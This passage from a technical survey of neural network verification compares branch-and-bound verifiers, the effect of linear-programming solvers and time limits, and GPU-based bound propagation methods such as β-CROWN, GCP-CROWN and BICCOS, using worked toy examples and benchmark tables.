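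On the reduced network, the comparison between BaBSR and MIPplanet was similar for properties that hold and properties that are violated, and MIPplanet's late lead came from difficult properties that hold. On the larger network, BaBSR led on both kinds, and by a very large margin on violated properties. It may have gained this margin by testing the LP solution at every node, which gives it a new candidate counterexample at the point where the relaxation allows the lowest output.

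The explanation for ERAN's change of rank is also untested. Its intermediate bounds take longer to compute than BaBSR's but may be tighter, which the researchers suggest helped it overtake MIPplanet on the larger network. ERAN also uses different relaxations, so its bounds are only one possible explanation.

The paper concludes more broadly that, when computing time is limited, choosing splits well may help more than tightening the relaxation. The evidence is that BaBSR succeeded where Planet, Reluplex and reluBaB failed. All four split ReLUs, but BaBSR differs from reluBaB in both its splitting rule and its bounds, and from the two SMT tools in almost everything else, including the LP solver. Comparing BaB with BaBSB isolates the effect of the splitting rule for inputs, but no such comparison is possible for ReLUs, because none of the five variants combines BaBSR's quick bounds with a naive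 choice of ReLU. reluBaB's failure could therefore come entirely from the time it spends on LPs.

### What makes a problem hard

PCAMNIST is a set of small networks that Bunel and colleagues built to vary one aspect of a problem at a time. Each network classifies a handwritten digit as odd or even. Its input is a chosen number of features from principal component analysis rather than the pixels. This method summarises an image by the directions in which images vary most. The property to verify is that the score for "odd" never exceeds the score for "even" by more than a set amount.

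Adjusting that amount makes the property true or false by any desired margin without changing the network. The base problem has 10 inputs, four layers of 25 units and a margin of 1,000. Each of the other problems changes one of these values. The margins range from −10,000, where the property is clearly false, to 10,000, where it is clearly true.

Properties that were true or false by a wide margin were easy to decide, and those with a margin near zero were much harder. Loose bounds are enough to prove a property that holds by a wide margin, but when the margin is small, the verifier has to keep splitting until its bounds are nearly exact. For example, the toy network's true minimum is −4, and a verifier that halves inputs and uses interval bounds can prove y > −9 with no split and y > −7 with one, but needs three for y > −5. When a property is false by a small margin, an attack has only a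 small region of counterexamples to find.

Problems also became harder with more inputs and with wider layers, which contain more ReLUs. The researchers also varied the number of layers but drew no conclusion from it. Almost all the tools slowed down on the same problems, which suggests that these problems are hard in themselves. MIPplanet's times were less regular, and the researchers suggest this may be because Gurobi switches strategies according to the size of the program.

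Across the whole set, BaBSR solved the easy problems fastest and MIPplanet did better on the difficult ones. The same crossover occurred on the reduced MNIST network, which has a different structure and was tested on a different kind of property.

The evidence on size is weaker than the evidence on the margin. There are only 27 problems, and Bunel and colleagues advise caution in generalising from them. Every change of size also required training a new network, and each setting was trained only once. Test accuracy rose from 87.3% at 5 inputs to 98.84% at 500. The networks may also have produced scores on different scales, in which case a margin of 1,000 would be large for one network and small for another. The margin experiments avoid these problems because they all use the same network.

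### Networks with duplicated units

TwinStream tests a weakness that the researchers expected in their own method. Each network contains two identical subnetworks that receive the same inputs, and the last layer adds a positive constant m to the difference between their outputs. That difference is always zero, so the output y always equals m and the property y > 0 holds. The 81 problems cover every combination of three values each for the number of inputs, the number of layers, the number of units per layer and m.

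The smallest network of this kind has one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLUs c and d that both compute ReLU(x), and the output y = c − d + m. The triangle relaxation treats the two ReLUs separately, so at x = 0 it allows c = 0 and d = ½, and the lower bound on y is m − ½. If m is less than ½, the verifier must split. BaBSR handles this case well because it gives d a score of ½ and c a score of 0, and splitting d raises the bound to m in both branches.

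BaBSR's score treats ReLUs as independent, which can make it misleading in larger networks. Suppose a layer contains three ReLUs that always change phase together, each with a score of 1, and an unrelated ReLU with a score of 2. BaBSR splits the unrelated one. But fixing any of the three also fixes the other two, so splitting one of them could remove an error of 3 instead of 2.

BaBSR's quick bounds add to the problem because they propagate the effect of a split to later layers but not to other ReLUs in the same layer. The verifier may therefore not detect that the matching ReLUs now have fixed phases, and may have to split them one by one. LP bounds can reveal these fixed phases.

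The results broadly agree with this account. Among the methods that split ReLUs, BaBSR did badly, and so did reluBaB, whose LPs can detect the duplicates but take too long. BaBSRL did better than either. It differs from BaBSR only in its LP bounds for one layer, so this is another comparison that isolates a single change. It suggests that spending some extra time on bounds helps when units depend on one another.

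BaB and BaBSB came last, although these networks have no more than 25 inputs. On an ordinary network, large parts of the input region often have outputs far above zero, and a verifier that splits inputs can discard them early. Here the output is m everywhere, so no part of the region has a larger margin that would make it easier to verify, and the verifier probably has to cut the whole region into small boxes.

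MIPplanet did best, though Bunel and colleagues do not explain its success in detail. Presolve probably helped, because a network with two identical halves has many redundant variables and constraints. The researchers expect MIPplanet to lose this advantage as networks grow and suggest that BaBSRL might then be the better choice, but they did not test larger networks of this kind.

TwinStream's weights are random because the networks were not designed to perform a task. Units in trained networks can also depend on one another, but rarely this completely. The set therefore shows that BaBSR's score can fail, but not how often it fails in practice.

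### Which method won on which kind of network

| Kind of network | Best results | Poor results |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow, 6 inputs | Planet, Reluplex and MIPplanet among the fastest | reluBaB, BlackBox |
| Deeper, 5 inputs | BaBSB | Planet, on violated properties |
| Small digit-parity networks | BaBSR on easy problems, MIPplanet on hard ones | No consistent loser reported |
| Convolutional, 1,226 ReLUs | BaBSR on easy problems, MIPplanet on the hardest | Planet, Reluplex, reluBaB and Neurify in the screening |
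| Convolutional, 4,804 ReLUs | BaBSR | Planet, Reluplex, reluBaB and Neurify in the screening |
| Small, with duplicated units | MIPplanet | BaB and BaBSB |

Branch-and-bound's two clearest wins came from different programs, BaBSB on ACAS Xu and BaBSR on the larger convolutional network. BaBSB was far too slow on images. The researchers left BaBSR out of the ACAS Xu test because they expected its loose bounds to be a handicap on a network where LP bounds were practical to compute. A user would have needed to choose between the two programs based on the number of inputs and the time each LP took.

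MIPplanet required no such choice of branching rule, and it was the best or close to the best method on the other four sets, at least on their hardest problems. The case for a search written specifically for neural networks was therefore strongest on a deep network with few inputs and on a convolutional network large enough to make every LP slow, where the general solver struggled.

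## How much of the measured gap is due to the linear-programming solver and the time limit?

In the first direct comparison, Reluplex and Planet used GLPK as their LP solver, and every other method used Gurobi. Bunel and colleagues mentioned GLPK without comment in the first version of their paper. In the 2020 version, they call the choice of solver a "key difference" and remind readers to take it into account, but they did not measure its effect. The SMT tools had the advantage in programming language, because they were written in C++ and the new methods in Python, which is slower at everything outside the LP solver.

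On ACAS Xu, MIPplanet used Gurobi and still solved fewer problems than Reluplex did with GLPK, which is evidence that Gurobi didn't decide the outcome there. BaBSB's lead over MIPplanet can't come from the LP library either, because both used Gurobi. It is still unclear how much of BaBSB's lead over the two SMT tools would remain if those tools used a faster solver.

### How much faster is Gurobi?

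The most useful figures come from Tjeng and colleagues, whose MIP verifier took ten times as long with GLPK as with Gurobi. Most of the images in that comparison needed no branching, so the ratio should reflect the solvers' LP speed more than their MIP search.

The tenfold difference is still a rough figure. GLPK's average of 35.8 seconds per image includes timeouts on almost 4% of the images. If each timeout lasted ten minutes, they would account for about 23 of those seconds, and GLPK would have been only about four times slower on the remaining images. The test also dates from 2017, and both solvers have changed since.

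*Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) compares HiGHS, a newer open-source solver, with Gurobi on problems that optimise the output of a trained network. The two solvers differed mainly on the largest networks. At 200,000 parameters, HiGHS came close to the time limit in several cases that Gurobi finished well within it. An ACAS Xu network has only about 13,000 parameters, so the gap may be small at that size, but the comparison does not include GLPK. *LP Solvers & Configuration*, part of the manual for the MATLAB verifier NNV, ranks the three LP solvers NNV can use, with Gurobi first, GLPK second and MATLAB's own solver last, but gives no times.

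Rankings from solver benchmarks may not carry over to the LPs inside a search tree, because the benchmarks usually time large LPs from scratch. In a search, a split changes the bounds on one ReLU, so the previous solution is nearly right. Simplex can start from that solution (a warm start) and may need only a few pivots to correct it. If the LP is also small, much of the time can be spent passing the problem to the solver and reading the answer, which a better algorithm does little to reduce.

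The best solver also depends on the task. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that ECOS was the fastest open-source solver for its LPs, which could take around ten seconds each. ECOS uses an interior-point method, which makes little use of a previous solution, so it would be poorly suited to a search that solves thousands of nearly identical LPs.

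BaBSB did not carry warm starts from one node to the next. Bunel and colleagues found it faster to build a new Gurobi model for every subproblem, adding one layer at a time and computing that layer's bounds before adding the next. For BaBSR, which solves one LP per node, they kept a single model and updated its constraints.

### Why Reluplex could not simply switch

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex's simplex engine by modifying GLPK's code. Reluplex's ReLU repairs and bound tightening work directly on GLPK's tableau, the table of simplex equations. After every 5,000 pivots, Reluplex measures the accumulated rounding error and rebuilds the tableau if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶. Gurobi is closed-source and normally takes a complete LP and returns a solution, so replacing GLPK with it would have meant redesigning much of Reluplex.

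Planet is less closely tied to GLPK. It solves complete LPs to compute bounds, check partial phase choices and shorten clauses, so replacing GLPK with Gurobi looks feasible. Bunel and colleagues kept GLPK in both tools.

### Counting nodes instead of seconds

On 20 of the ACAS Xu properties, Bunel and colleagues recorded the average time each method spent on a node. Dividing the time limit by this figure shows roughly how many nodes a method can examine:

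| Method | LP solver | Seconds per node | Nodes in 100 seconds | Nodes in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | GLPK | 0.0015 | 67,000 | 4.8 million |
| MIPplanet | Gurobi | 0.017 | 5,900 | 424,000 |
| Reluplex | GLPK, modified | 0.30 | 330 | 24,000 |
| reluBaB | Gurobi | 1.69 | 59 | 4,300 |
| BaBSB | Gurobi | 1.81 | 55 | 4,000 |
| BaB | Gurobi | 2.11 | 47 | 3,400 |

The figure for Reluplex agrees with its developers' tests. Over all the ACAS Xu runs that finished, Katz and colleagues recorded 877,353 seconds and 3,010,936 splits, or 0.29 seconds per split. But on the only network for which property 2 holds, Reluplex made 88,388 splits in 463 seconds, or about 0.005 seconds per split. Unless that is a misprint, the time per split can vary more than fiftyfold even with the same LP library and network size.

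Planet used the slower LP library but still examined nodes about 1,200 times as fast as BaBSB, because it does less work at each node. Planet passes bounds through the network and solves an LP only when it can deduce no more phases, whereas BaBSB may solve 600 LPs per node to update the intermediate bounds. If BaBSB solves all 600, its 1.81 seconds per node is about 3 milliseconds per LP, including the time spent in Python. BaBSB's 4,000 nodes would then require 2.4 million LPs, so the two tools differ much less in total work than in number of nodes.

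Node counts separate the size of the tree from the speed of the solver. A search that needs 10,000 nodes needs them whether each LP takes one millisecond or ten, although two solvers can return different solutions to the same LP, which may change later splits. If Planet is still running when BaBSB settles a property, Planet must already have examined about 1,200 times as many nodes as BaBSB. In a tree where every split doubles the number of nodes, that is about ten extra levels.

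Bunel and colleagues also plotted how many nodes each method needed on these 20 properties. Their own methods needed far fewer than the earlier tools, so the advantage in tree size is real, although BaBSB does much more work at each node than Planet does.

### What a tenfold faster backend could change

Suppose LP solving takes up a share s of a tool's running time, and a new backend solves LPs k times faster. The whole tool then becomes

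1 / (1 − s + s/k)

times faster. With k = 10, the gain is 1.8 if LPs take half the time and 5.3 if they take 90% of it. On large image classifiers the share is close to 1. In *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, one LP took about 1.1, 4.9 or 9.6 seconds on three CIFAR networks of increasing size, while choosing the next split took at most 0.08 seconds. For the ACAS Xu runs, neither version of the comparison gives the share.

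If a faster solver made Reluplex as a whole run ten times faster, which is the most generous assumption, it could do in two hours what took it twenty. In Katz and colleagues' long runs, properties 5, 8 and 10 took Reluplex between 5 and 11 hours each, and all three would finish in under 70 minutes. Property 9 would still need 2.8 hours and property 6 about 5 hours, both over the two-hour limit. Without that limit, Reluplex settled 166 of 171 problems (97%) on a nearly identical set. A faster solver could therefore have closed much of the gap between Reluplex's 79% and BaBSB's 98%.

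A tenfold speedup would have closed only part of the speed gap between Reluplex and BaBSB. BaBSB matched Reluplex's two-hour total in about a hundredth of the time, roughly 72 seconds. A Reluplex ten times faster would need 12 minutes, still ten times as long as BaBSB. For Planet, the same speedup would raise the number of nodes it could process in two hours from 4.8 million to 48 million, enough for just over three more levels of a search tree that doubles at each level.

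reluBaB and Planet differ in LP library, programming language and clause learning as well as in their bounds. Gurobi's speed alone can't explain reluBaB's lead, because reluBaB's nodes took about 1,100 times as long as Planet's by the estimates above. reluBaB must have searched a smaller tree, whether because it rebuilt its bounds or because random samples ended some searches early.

The choice of LP solver could still have determined which method did better. With a solver ten times slower, reluBaB would have examined only about 430 nodes in two hours and might have done worse than Planet. Recomputing every bound at every node is worthwhile only if the LPs can be solved quickly enough.

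### Changing the solver inside one tool

The cleanest test would change only the linear-programming backend. Marabou is well suited to this because it began as a new implementation of Reluplex with its own simplex engine, and the version described in *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) can run its search procedure on either that engine or Gurobi. *Marabou 2.0* notes that an external solver can be more efficient but requires a commercial licence, and it gives no figure for the gain.

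Adding equations after a split forces simplex to recompute its tableau from scratch. Marabou 2.0 instead sets up extra variables at the start, so that each split only changes the bounds on existing variables. The Marabou 2.0 paper reports that this cut the running time of its own simplex engine by more than half. In the preprocessor, a better data structure made one bound-tightening step about 60 times faster. Programming details can therefore matter as much as the choice of solver library, and they affect any comparison between two research prototypes.

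Marabou can also preprocess the problem and then pass all of it to Gurobi as a MIP. Wu and colleagues added this mode because Gurobi and Marabou's own search can do well on different problems.

A specialised verifier can be slower than Gurobi as a backend. *FocusBranch* (2026) verifies networks against attacks that may change only a few pixels, and it passes the subproblems it can't split to Gurobi. Its developers kept Gurobi partly to make the comparison fairer, since the competing tools also used it. When they replaced it with the specialised verifier α,β-CROWN on their smallest network, the average running time was ten times as long.

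### nnenum and the case for GLPK

nnenum is a verifier written in Python that uses only ordinary processors. In the 2026 competition it solved 183 of the 186 ACAS Xu problems (98.4%), including all 139 whose properties hold, with one penalty for an incorrect result. Did it do this with GLPK? The tool description published by Ladner and colleagues says that nnenum uses GLPK, but also lists a Gurobi licence as optional. Their overview of the tools shows no licence for nnenum, and Stanley Bak, its developer, also names GLPK in the documentation. GLPK therefore probably solved the LPs, although the competition report does not state which solver ran.

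If so, GLPK did not prevent a high score on these networks. The processor time is also comparable with that of the first experiments. nnenum had 64 virtual processors for up to 116 seconds per problem, or 7,424 processor-seconds, and Reluplex had one core for 7,200 seconds. nnenum benefits from a newer machine but loses some processor time to imperfect parallelism. It also needs fewer LPs than a purely LP-based search, because it first computes quick bounds with zonotopes, symmetric shapes that are easy to pass through a network's layers.

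Another entry, n2v, used HiGHS and solved only 63.4% of the same problems. This is weak evidence about HiGHS, because n2v and nnenum differ in almost everything else, but it does show that a tool's LP library is a poor predictor of its rank. It can also be unclear which library a tool used. NNV's manual calls Gurobi the solver of choice for competition entries, yet the competition's overview lists only a MATLAB licence for NNV.

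### When the time limit picks the winner

If solving LPs takes up nearly all the running time, a faster solver has the same effect as a longer time limit. The choice of limit can also favour one method, because tools that process each node quickly tend to do better under short limits, while those with smaller search trees tend to do better under long ones.

The time limit can change which method solves more problems, as two hypothetical problems show when combined with the node times in the table. If the first problem takes Planet 500 nodes and BaBSB 5, Planet would finish in 0.75 seconds and BaBSB in 9. If the second takes Planet 50 million nodes and BaBSB 1,000, Planet would need 21 hours and BaBSB half an hour. With a 5-second limit, Planet would solve one problem and BaBSB none, but with a one-hour limit BaBSB would solve both and Planet still only one.

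The curves for BaBSR and MIPplanet crossed on the reduced MNIST network, with MIPplanet slightly ahead at the end of the one-hour limit. BaBSR would have been the clear winner under a much shorter limit. A longer limit might have widened MIPplanet's lead, especially if BaBSR's scores become less useful deep in the tree. One crossing near the limit is not enough to show that MIPplanet is better on hard problems.

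Problems that finish close to the time limit add some noise. *FocusBranch* warns that timing differences between runs can occasionally change the outcome of these problems, because an early version of the tool planned its search from measured running times. Limits inside a tool also matter. Bunel and colleagues ran ERAN with a ten-second limit on its internal MIPs, as its developers advised, and a different limit might have changed its ranking.

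### What the 100-second screening may have hidden

The screening for the convolutional networks used only problems that MIPplanet could solve within 100 seconds, so it could not reveal the advantage of a method that starts slowly but does well on problems MIPplanet finds difficult. On the larger network, BaBSR later solved many problems that MIPplanet did not, and ERAN, which had only matched MIPplanet in the screening, beat it.

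For Planet, the short time limit and the slow library made each other worse. Before its search begins, Planet has to bound every ReLU with LPs, as reluBaB does. On the reduced network, one round of this takes about 7 minutes with Gurobi, or about 70 minutes with GLPK if GLPK is ten times slower. Planet would therefore have failed a 100-second test with either library. In a one-hour run, it would have had more than 50 minutes left for the search with Gurobi, but would not have finished the first round of bounds with GLPK. Planet's search probably never started in the screening, so its complete failure there is no evidence about the search itself. Its results on ACAS Xu still give little reason to expect that it would have caught up with BaBSR.

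### Controls for a fair comparison

The simplest missing experiment is to run BaBSB and reluBaB on GLPK instead of Gurobi. Both methods solve complete LPs, so this would avoid the difficulty of fitting Gurobi into Reluplex, and it would show how much of their lead depends on the faster library.

Methods that search differently should also start from the same intermediate bounds, as BaBSR and MIPplanet did on the convolutional networks, and run on the same number of processor cores. Bunel and colleagues limited every tool to one core, which prevented Gurobi from gaining an advantage by running in parallel.

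Results should include node counts as well as times. *Fast and Complete* (2020) reports the time, the number of branches and the share of timeouts for each method, including BaBSR and MIPplanet. A method with few branches and a long running time may need a faster LP solver, whereas one with millions of branches probably needs better bounds or splits. For runs that time out, the count is only a lower limit on the size of the tree, and leaving those runs out of the average would make the methods that time out most often look better than they are.

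## What changed when graphics processors replaced linear-programming solvers?

On the larger image classifiers, a single LP could take seconds, so a verifier that solved one for every subproblem could examine only a few thousand in an hour. Around 2020, researchers began to replace the LP solver with bound propagation, which computes a lower bound on y by passing linear expressions through the layers. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which a graphics processor (GPU) can do for many subproblems at once. The best-known verifier of this kind, α,β-CROWN, is named after CROWN, a bound-propagation method from 2018, and two sets of adjustable numbers that later papers added.

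### Backward bound propagation

BaBSR scored its splits with a backward pass borrowed from Wong and Kolter, which replaces ReLUs with straight lines, working from the output back to the inputs. It still solved an LP for the bound that decided whether a subproblem could be closed. CROWN makes the same kind of backward pass, and a verifier built on CROWN uses it to compute that bound too, instead of solving an LP.

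The choice of line depends on a sign. Let w be the weight of a ReLU's output h in the current expression, z the ReLU's input, and l < 0 < u the bounds on z. Then

w·h ≥ w·u(z − l)/(u − l) if w < 0,

w·h ≥ w·α·z if w ≥ 0, for any α from 0 to 1.

When w is negative, a large h lowers y, so CROWN uses the upper side of Planet's triangle. When w is positive, a small h lowers y, so CROWN uses a line through the origin, with slope α, that stays on or below the ReLU's graph. A slope of 0 gives h ≥ 0, and a slope of 1 gives h ≥ z. BaBSR fixed α at u/(u − l).

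In the toy network, both weights are −1, so CROWN uses the two upper lines. As with Neurify's symbolic bounds, the terms in x1 and x2 cancel, which gives y ≥ −4 without solving an LP.

### Choosing the slopes

The toy property doesn't use α, because neither weight is positive. Suppose the output were a + b, which equals |x1 + x2| and is never negative. With a slope of 1 for a and 0 for b, the lower bound is x1 + x2, which can be as low as −4. With equal slopes, the two terms cancel and the bound is 0, the true minimum.

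α-CROWN looks for good slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that raises the bound. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop after a few steps without making the proof unsound.

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared the precision and speed of α-CROWN and an LP on seven image classifiers, with 200 images each and no branching. When the LP used the intermediate bounds that α-CROWN had computed, the two methods proved exactly the same share of images robust on all seven networks, but the LP took between 15 and about 360 times as long. On one of the CIFAR-10 networks, both proved 45% of the images robust, α-CROWN in 4 seconds per image and the LP in 1,451.

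The same test shows how strongly an LP's results depend on its intermediate bounds. On the MNIST network, the LP verified 0.5% of the images with Wong and Kolter's bounds, 3.5% with CROWN's and 14% with optimised bounds. Tjeng and colleagues had found the same dependence in MIPVerify.

### Multipliers for split constraints

CROWN minimises its final expression over the whole input box, even after a split, when only part of the box belongs to the subproblem. This can make the bound looser than necessary. An LP solver can include the split's constraint in the minimisation, but CROWN cannot.

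β-CROWN, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced, adds the constraint with a multiplier β ≥ 0. In the branch where a ReLU is active, z ≥ 0, so subtracting βz from a lower bound can only lower it further, and the bound stays valid. In the inactive branch, z ≤ 0, and adding βz is safe for the same reason. One step of the backward pass then replaces w·h as follows:

| State of the ReLU | Multiple of z | Constant |
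|---|---|---|
| Unstable, w ≥ 0 | αw | 0 |
| Unstable, w < 0 | wu/(u − l) | −wul/(u − l) |
| Split, active | w − β | 0 |
| Split, inactive | β | 0 |

The added term can only lower the expression at inputs inside the subproblem. It helps because it raises the expression at inputs outside the subproblem, so these inputs no longer determine the minimum over the box.

Take the toy network after a split that makes a active, so that x1 + x2 ≥ 0. The input of b is −(x1 + x2), and CROWN still gives it an upper bound of 4. With a multiplier,

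−(x1 + x2) ≤ −(x1 + x2) + β(x1 + x2) = (β − 1)(x1 + x2).

Over the whole box, the right-hand side is at most 4 when β = 0, 2 when β = ½ and 0 when β = 1. The last bound proves that b is inactive, so the verifier needs no second split. Solving an LP would give the same result.

This agreement holds in general. Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed intermediate bounds, the best choice of α and β gives exactly the optimum of the LP with triangle relaxations and split constraints. They use 20 gradient steps, which may not reach that optimum. But bound propagation can also shrink the triangles by adjusting the slopes and multipliers used to compute the intermediate bounds, which an LP with fixed triangles can't do.

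In their main experiments, the researchers optimised the intermediate bounds only once, before the first split, and afterwards updated only those of the ReLUs they had split. Recomputing all of them at every node gave tighter bounds but took too long. BaBSR and reluBaB had already shown the same trade-off with LPs.

### Many subproblems at once

The subproblems in a search share the network's weights and differ only in their bounds, splits, slopes and multipliers, so a verifier can stack them and bound them all with one series of matrix operations. On three CIFAR-10 networks, Wang and colleagues took up to 1,024 subproblems at a time, split each in two and bounded all the halves together. If the property holds, the verifier must eventually close every open subproblem, so it does no unnecessary work by processing many in parallel.

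The GPU's advantage depends on having enough subproblems to fill it and enough memory to hold them. On the Base network, searches averaged about 208,000 branches and took 0.6 milliseconds per branch. On the Deep network, they averaged 41 branches and took 140 milliseconds per branch, including any fixed overhead. Batches were smaller for larger networks, with 10 subproblems at a time for a bigger convolutional network and 8 for a residual one, on a GPU with 24 GB of memory.

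### What keeps the search complete

An earlier GPU verifier, presented in *Fast and Complete*, used CROWN without multipliers and still needed an LP solver to guarantee an answer. Some combinations of ReLU phases are impossible, but CROWN can't detect them because it ignores the split constraints. A subproblem with an impossible combination could stay open even after the verifier had split every ReLU.

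With multipliers, the bound itself reveals the contradiction. Suppose the two toy ReLUs had inputs x1 + x2 − 1 and −x1 − x2 − 1. No input makes both active. If both multipliers equal β, the bound in that branch is

y ≥ −(1 + β)(x1 + x2 − 1) − (1 + β)(−x1 − x2 − 1) = 2 + 2β,

which grows without limit as β rises. Once it exceeds a value that the network is known to reach, the verifier can discard the subproblem as empty.

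If the subproblem does contain inputs, the network is linear there once all its ReLUs are split. No relaxation remains, so α plays no part and only β has to be chosen. Choosing β is a concave problem, so gradient ascent can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global. With a suitable step-size rule, the bound converges to the exact minimum. The search is therefore complete without an LP solver, at least in exact arithmetic. In practice, most runs finish or time out long before splitting every ReLU.

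### The 2021 comparison with BaBSR and MIPplanet

Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with the earlier methods on three small CIFAR-10 convolutional networks, Base, Wide and Deep. Each network had 100 robustness properties, with a one-hour limit for each property. The figures are now mainly of historical interest. Each cell gives the mean time, the mean number of branches and the share of properties that timed out.

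| Method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPplanet | 2,850 s; 68% | 2,418 s; 46% | 2,302 s; 40% |
| BaBSR with LPs | 2,368 s; 1,021 branches; 36% | 2,871 s; 813; 49% | 2,751 s; 401; 39% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR's splits | 226 s; 509,609; 6% | 118 s; 217,691; 3% | 6.1 s; 205; 0% |
| β-CROWN, FSB splits | 118 s; 208,018; 3% | 78 s; 116,913; 2% | 5.7 s; 41; 0% |

De Palma and colleagues' filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the few ReLUs that BaBSR's score ranks highest, computes quick bounds for each possible split and picks the split that improves the bounds most. The methods in the last two rows run the same code and differ only in their branching rule, so comparing them isolates the effect of FSB. On Base, FSB cut the number of branches by more than half and halved the timeouts.

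The other differences have several causes. The researchers copied the figures for MIPplanet and BaBSR from earlier papers instead of rerunning the tools, so the hardware may differ. The methods in the second and third rows both use BaBSR's score, so comparing them is the closest available test of replacing the LP. On Base, BaBSR took about 2.3 seconds per branch with LPs and β-CROWN took 0.4 milliseconds, a factor of about 5,000.

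It would be easy to credit the GPU with all of this. But Wang and colleagues also ran β-CROWN with FSB on ordinary processors:

| Hardware | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 processor core | 249 s; 7,886 branches; 4% | 178 s; 2,750; 4% | 47 s; 41; 0% |
| 16 processor cores | 223 s; 10,271; 4% | 172 s; 4,087; 4% | 44 s; 41; 0% |
| 1 GPU | 118 s; 208,018; 3% | 78 s; 116,913; 2% | 5.7 s; 41; 0% |

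On these networks, no longer solving LPs made a larger difference than moving to a GPU. On a single core, β-CROWN was more than nine times as fast as BaBSR on Base, with 4% timeouts instead of 36%. None of that gain comes from a GPU, though some must come from FSB and perhaps from a newer processor.

The GPU's own contribution is clearest on Deep, where every version searched the same number of branches and the GPU was eight times as fast as one core. On Base, the GPU examined 26 times as many branches but solved only one more property in a hundred. If each timeout counts as an hour, the solved properties averaged about 110 seconds on one core and 11 on the GPU. The remaining properties needed much larger trees, and if each level of splits doubles the number of branches, examining 26 times as many adds fewer than five levels. Wang and colleagues expect GPUs to help more on larger networks.

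### A MIP solver with better bounds

General MIP solvers were still useful for image classifiers when given good bounds, even though MIPplanet had timed out on 68% of the Base properties. In the same group's next paper, *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave Gurobi the intermediate bounds computed by α-CROWN and used it to complete the verification. α-CROWN+MIP timed out on 3% of the Base properties and on none of the others. On Wide it solved two properties that β-CROWN had not, although its average time was longer.

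MIPplanet also used Gurobi, so the improvement probably comes mostly from the bounds, with some help from newer software and hardware.

On 72 properties of residual CIFAR-10 networks from the 2021 competition, α-CROWN+MIP proved 46, while α,β-CROWN had proved 58. On the largest of the seven classifiers in another test set, α-CROWN+MIP verified 27% of the images in up to ten minutes each, compared with 46.5% for β-CROWN. It remains useful for smaller networks, and Ladner and colleagues list it as one of the methods in the 2026 version of α,β-CROWN. The original β-CROWN experiments also relied on a MIP solver for some small fully connected networks, where tightening intermediate bounds with Gurobi took most of the time budget before the GPU search began.

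### Cutting planes inside bound propagation

Zhang and colleagues found that Gurobi explored far fewer branches in the α-CROWN+MIP runs than specialised verifiers did. It often needed little branching because it first found strong cutting planes, including some that linked ReLUs in several layers. β-CROWN could not use such cutting planes.

GCP-CROWN gives it one. Each cutting plane receives its own multiplier, in the same way as a split constraint. Two of the inequalities from Anderson and colleagues, which prove the toy property even when the bounds on the ReLU inputs are loose, are a − x1 − 2 ≤ 0 and b + x1 − 2 ≤ 0. Adding a nonnegative multiple of each to y can only lower it, and if both multipliers are 1,

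y ≥ −a − b + (a − x1 − 2) + (b + x1 − 2) = −4.

In a real network, the verifier finds the multipliers by gradient ascent, along with α and β.

The cutting planes come from CPLEX, a commercial MIP solver, because Gurobi can't export the cuts it generates. Zhang and colleagues turn off CPLEX's branching so that it only generates cuts. CPLEX works on the original, unsplit problem, so every cut is valid throughout the tree. It runs on the CPU while the GPU searches the tree, and new cuts are added to the search as they arrive. If none arrive, the search continues as plain β-CROWN.

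This changes which subproblem the verifier should take first. Most branch-and-bound verifiers start with the lowest bound, but GCP-CROWN starts with the highest because the easiest subproblems can be closed before good cuts are available, while the hard ones benefit from having those cuts.

| Method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN (no cuts) | 118 s; 208,018 branches; 3% | 78 s; 116,913; 2% | 5.7 s; 41; 0% |
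| α-CROWN+MIP | 336 s; 8,523; 3% | 204 s; 2,030; 0% | 77 s; 1,364; 0% |
| GCP-CROWN with MIP cuts | 4.1 s; 2,581; 0% | 3.0 s; 2,095; 0% | 3.9 s; 111; 0% |

With cuts, the number of branches on Base fell by a factor of 80 and the last three timeouts disappeared. Most of the fall in average time comes from those timeouts, which lasted an hour each and account for 108 seconds of β-CROWN's 118-second average. On Deep, which was already easy, cuts saved little. The comparison nearly isolates the effect of the cuts because the two methods share their code, but the search order also changed, and the β-CROWN row repeats the figures from 2021.

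On oval21, a harder set of 30 properties, GCP-CROWN proved 23, α-CROWN+MIP proved 15, and the best tools in the 2021 competition proved 11. At most 27 could be true, because an attack had already found counterexamples to three.

### Learned clauses return as cutting planes

A MIP solver may find no cuts in time on a large network. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, get their cuts from the search itself. Their method, BICCOS, turns every closed subproblem into an inequality. Let A be the ReLUs that the search had made active there and N those it had made inactive, and let pᵢ be the switch from the MIP encoding, 1 for active and 0 for inactive. The cut is

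Σ pᵢ (over A) − Σ pᵢ (over N) ≤ |A| − 1.

This inequality excludes only the combination of phases that the verifier has just ruled out. If the closed subproblem had both toy ReLUs active, the cut is p_a + p_b ≤ 1. Planet would record the same fact as the clause "a is inactive or b is inactive". So BICCOS learns clauses, although its developers took the idea from optimisation and call the results cutting planes. One advantage of writing a clause as an inequality is that it can tighten a relaxation while the switches are still fractional. A SAT solver can use the clause only after all but one of its statements have become false.

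BICCOS has to shorten its cuts, as Planet did its clauses, because a cut that lists every split on the path is useless in the tree that produced it. Planet used elastic filtering, which required solving several LPs. Zhou and colleagues instead rank the splits by how much each one raised the lower bound. They keep every split whose multiplier is above zero, drop a share of the lowest-ranked others, and recompute the bound by propagation. If the proof still succeeds, the shorter list becomes the cut, and they try dropping more splits. If b's phase alone had been enough in the toy example, the cut would be p_b ≤ 0, which would also settle b in the branch where a is inactive.

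Two changes to the search help BICCOS produce short cutting planes. It explores the tree level by level, because subproblems near the root have fewer splits. Before the main search, it also grows several shallow trees with different splits. A cut from one tree is valid in all of them and is less likely to be redundant in the others. After a short time limit, BICCOS keeps only the tree it has expanded most often.

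Zhou and colleagues reran β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, so the three columns of results are directly comparable. The networks in the last three sets have 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters.

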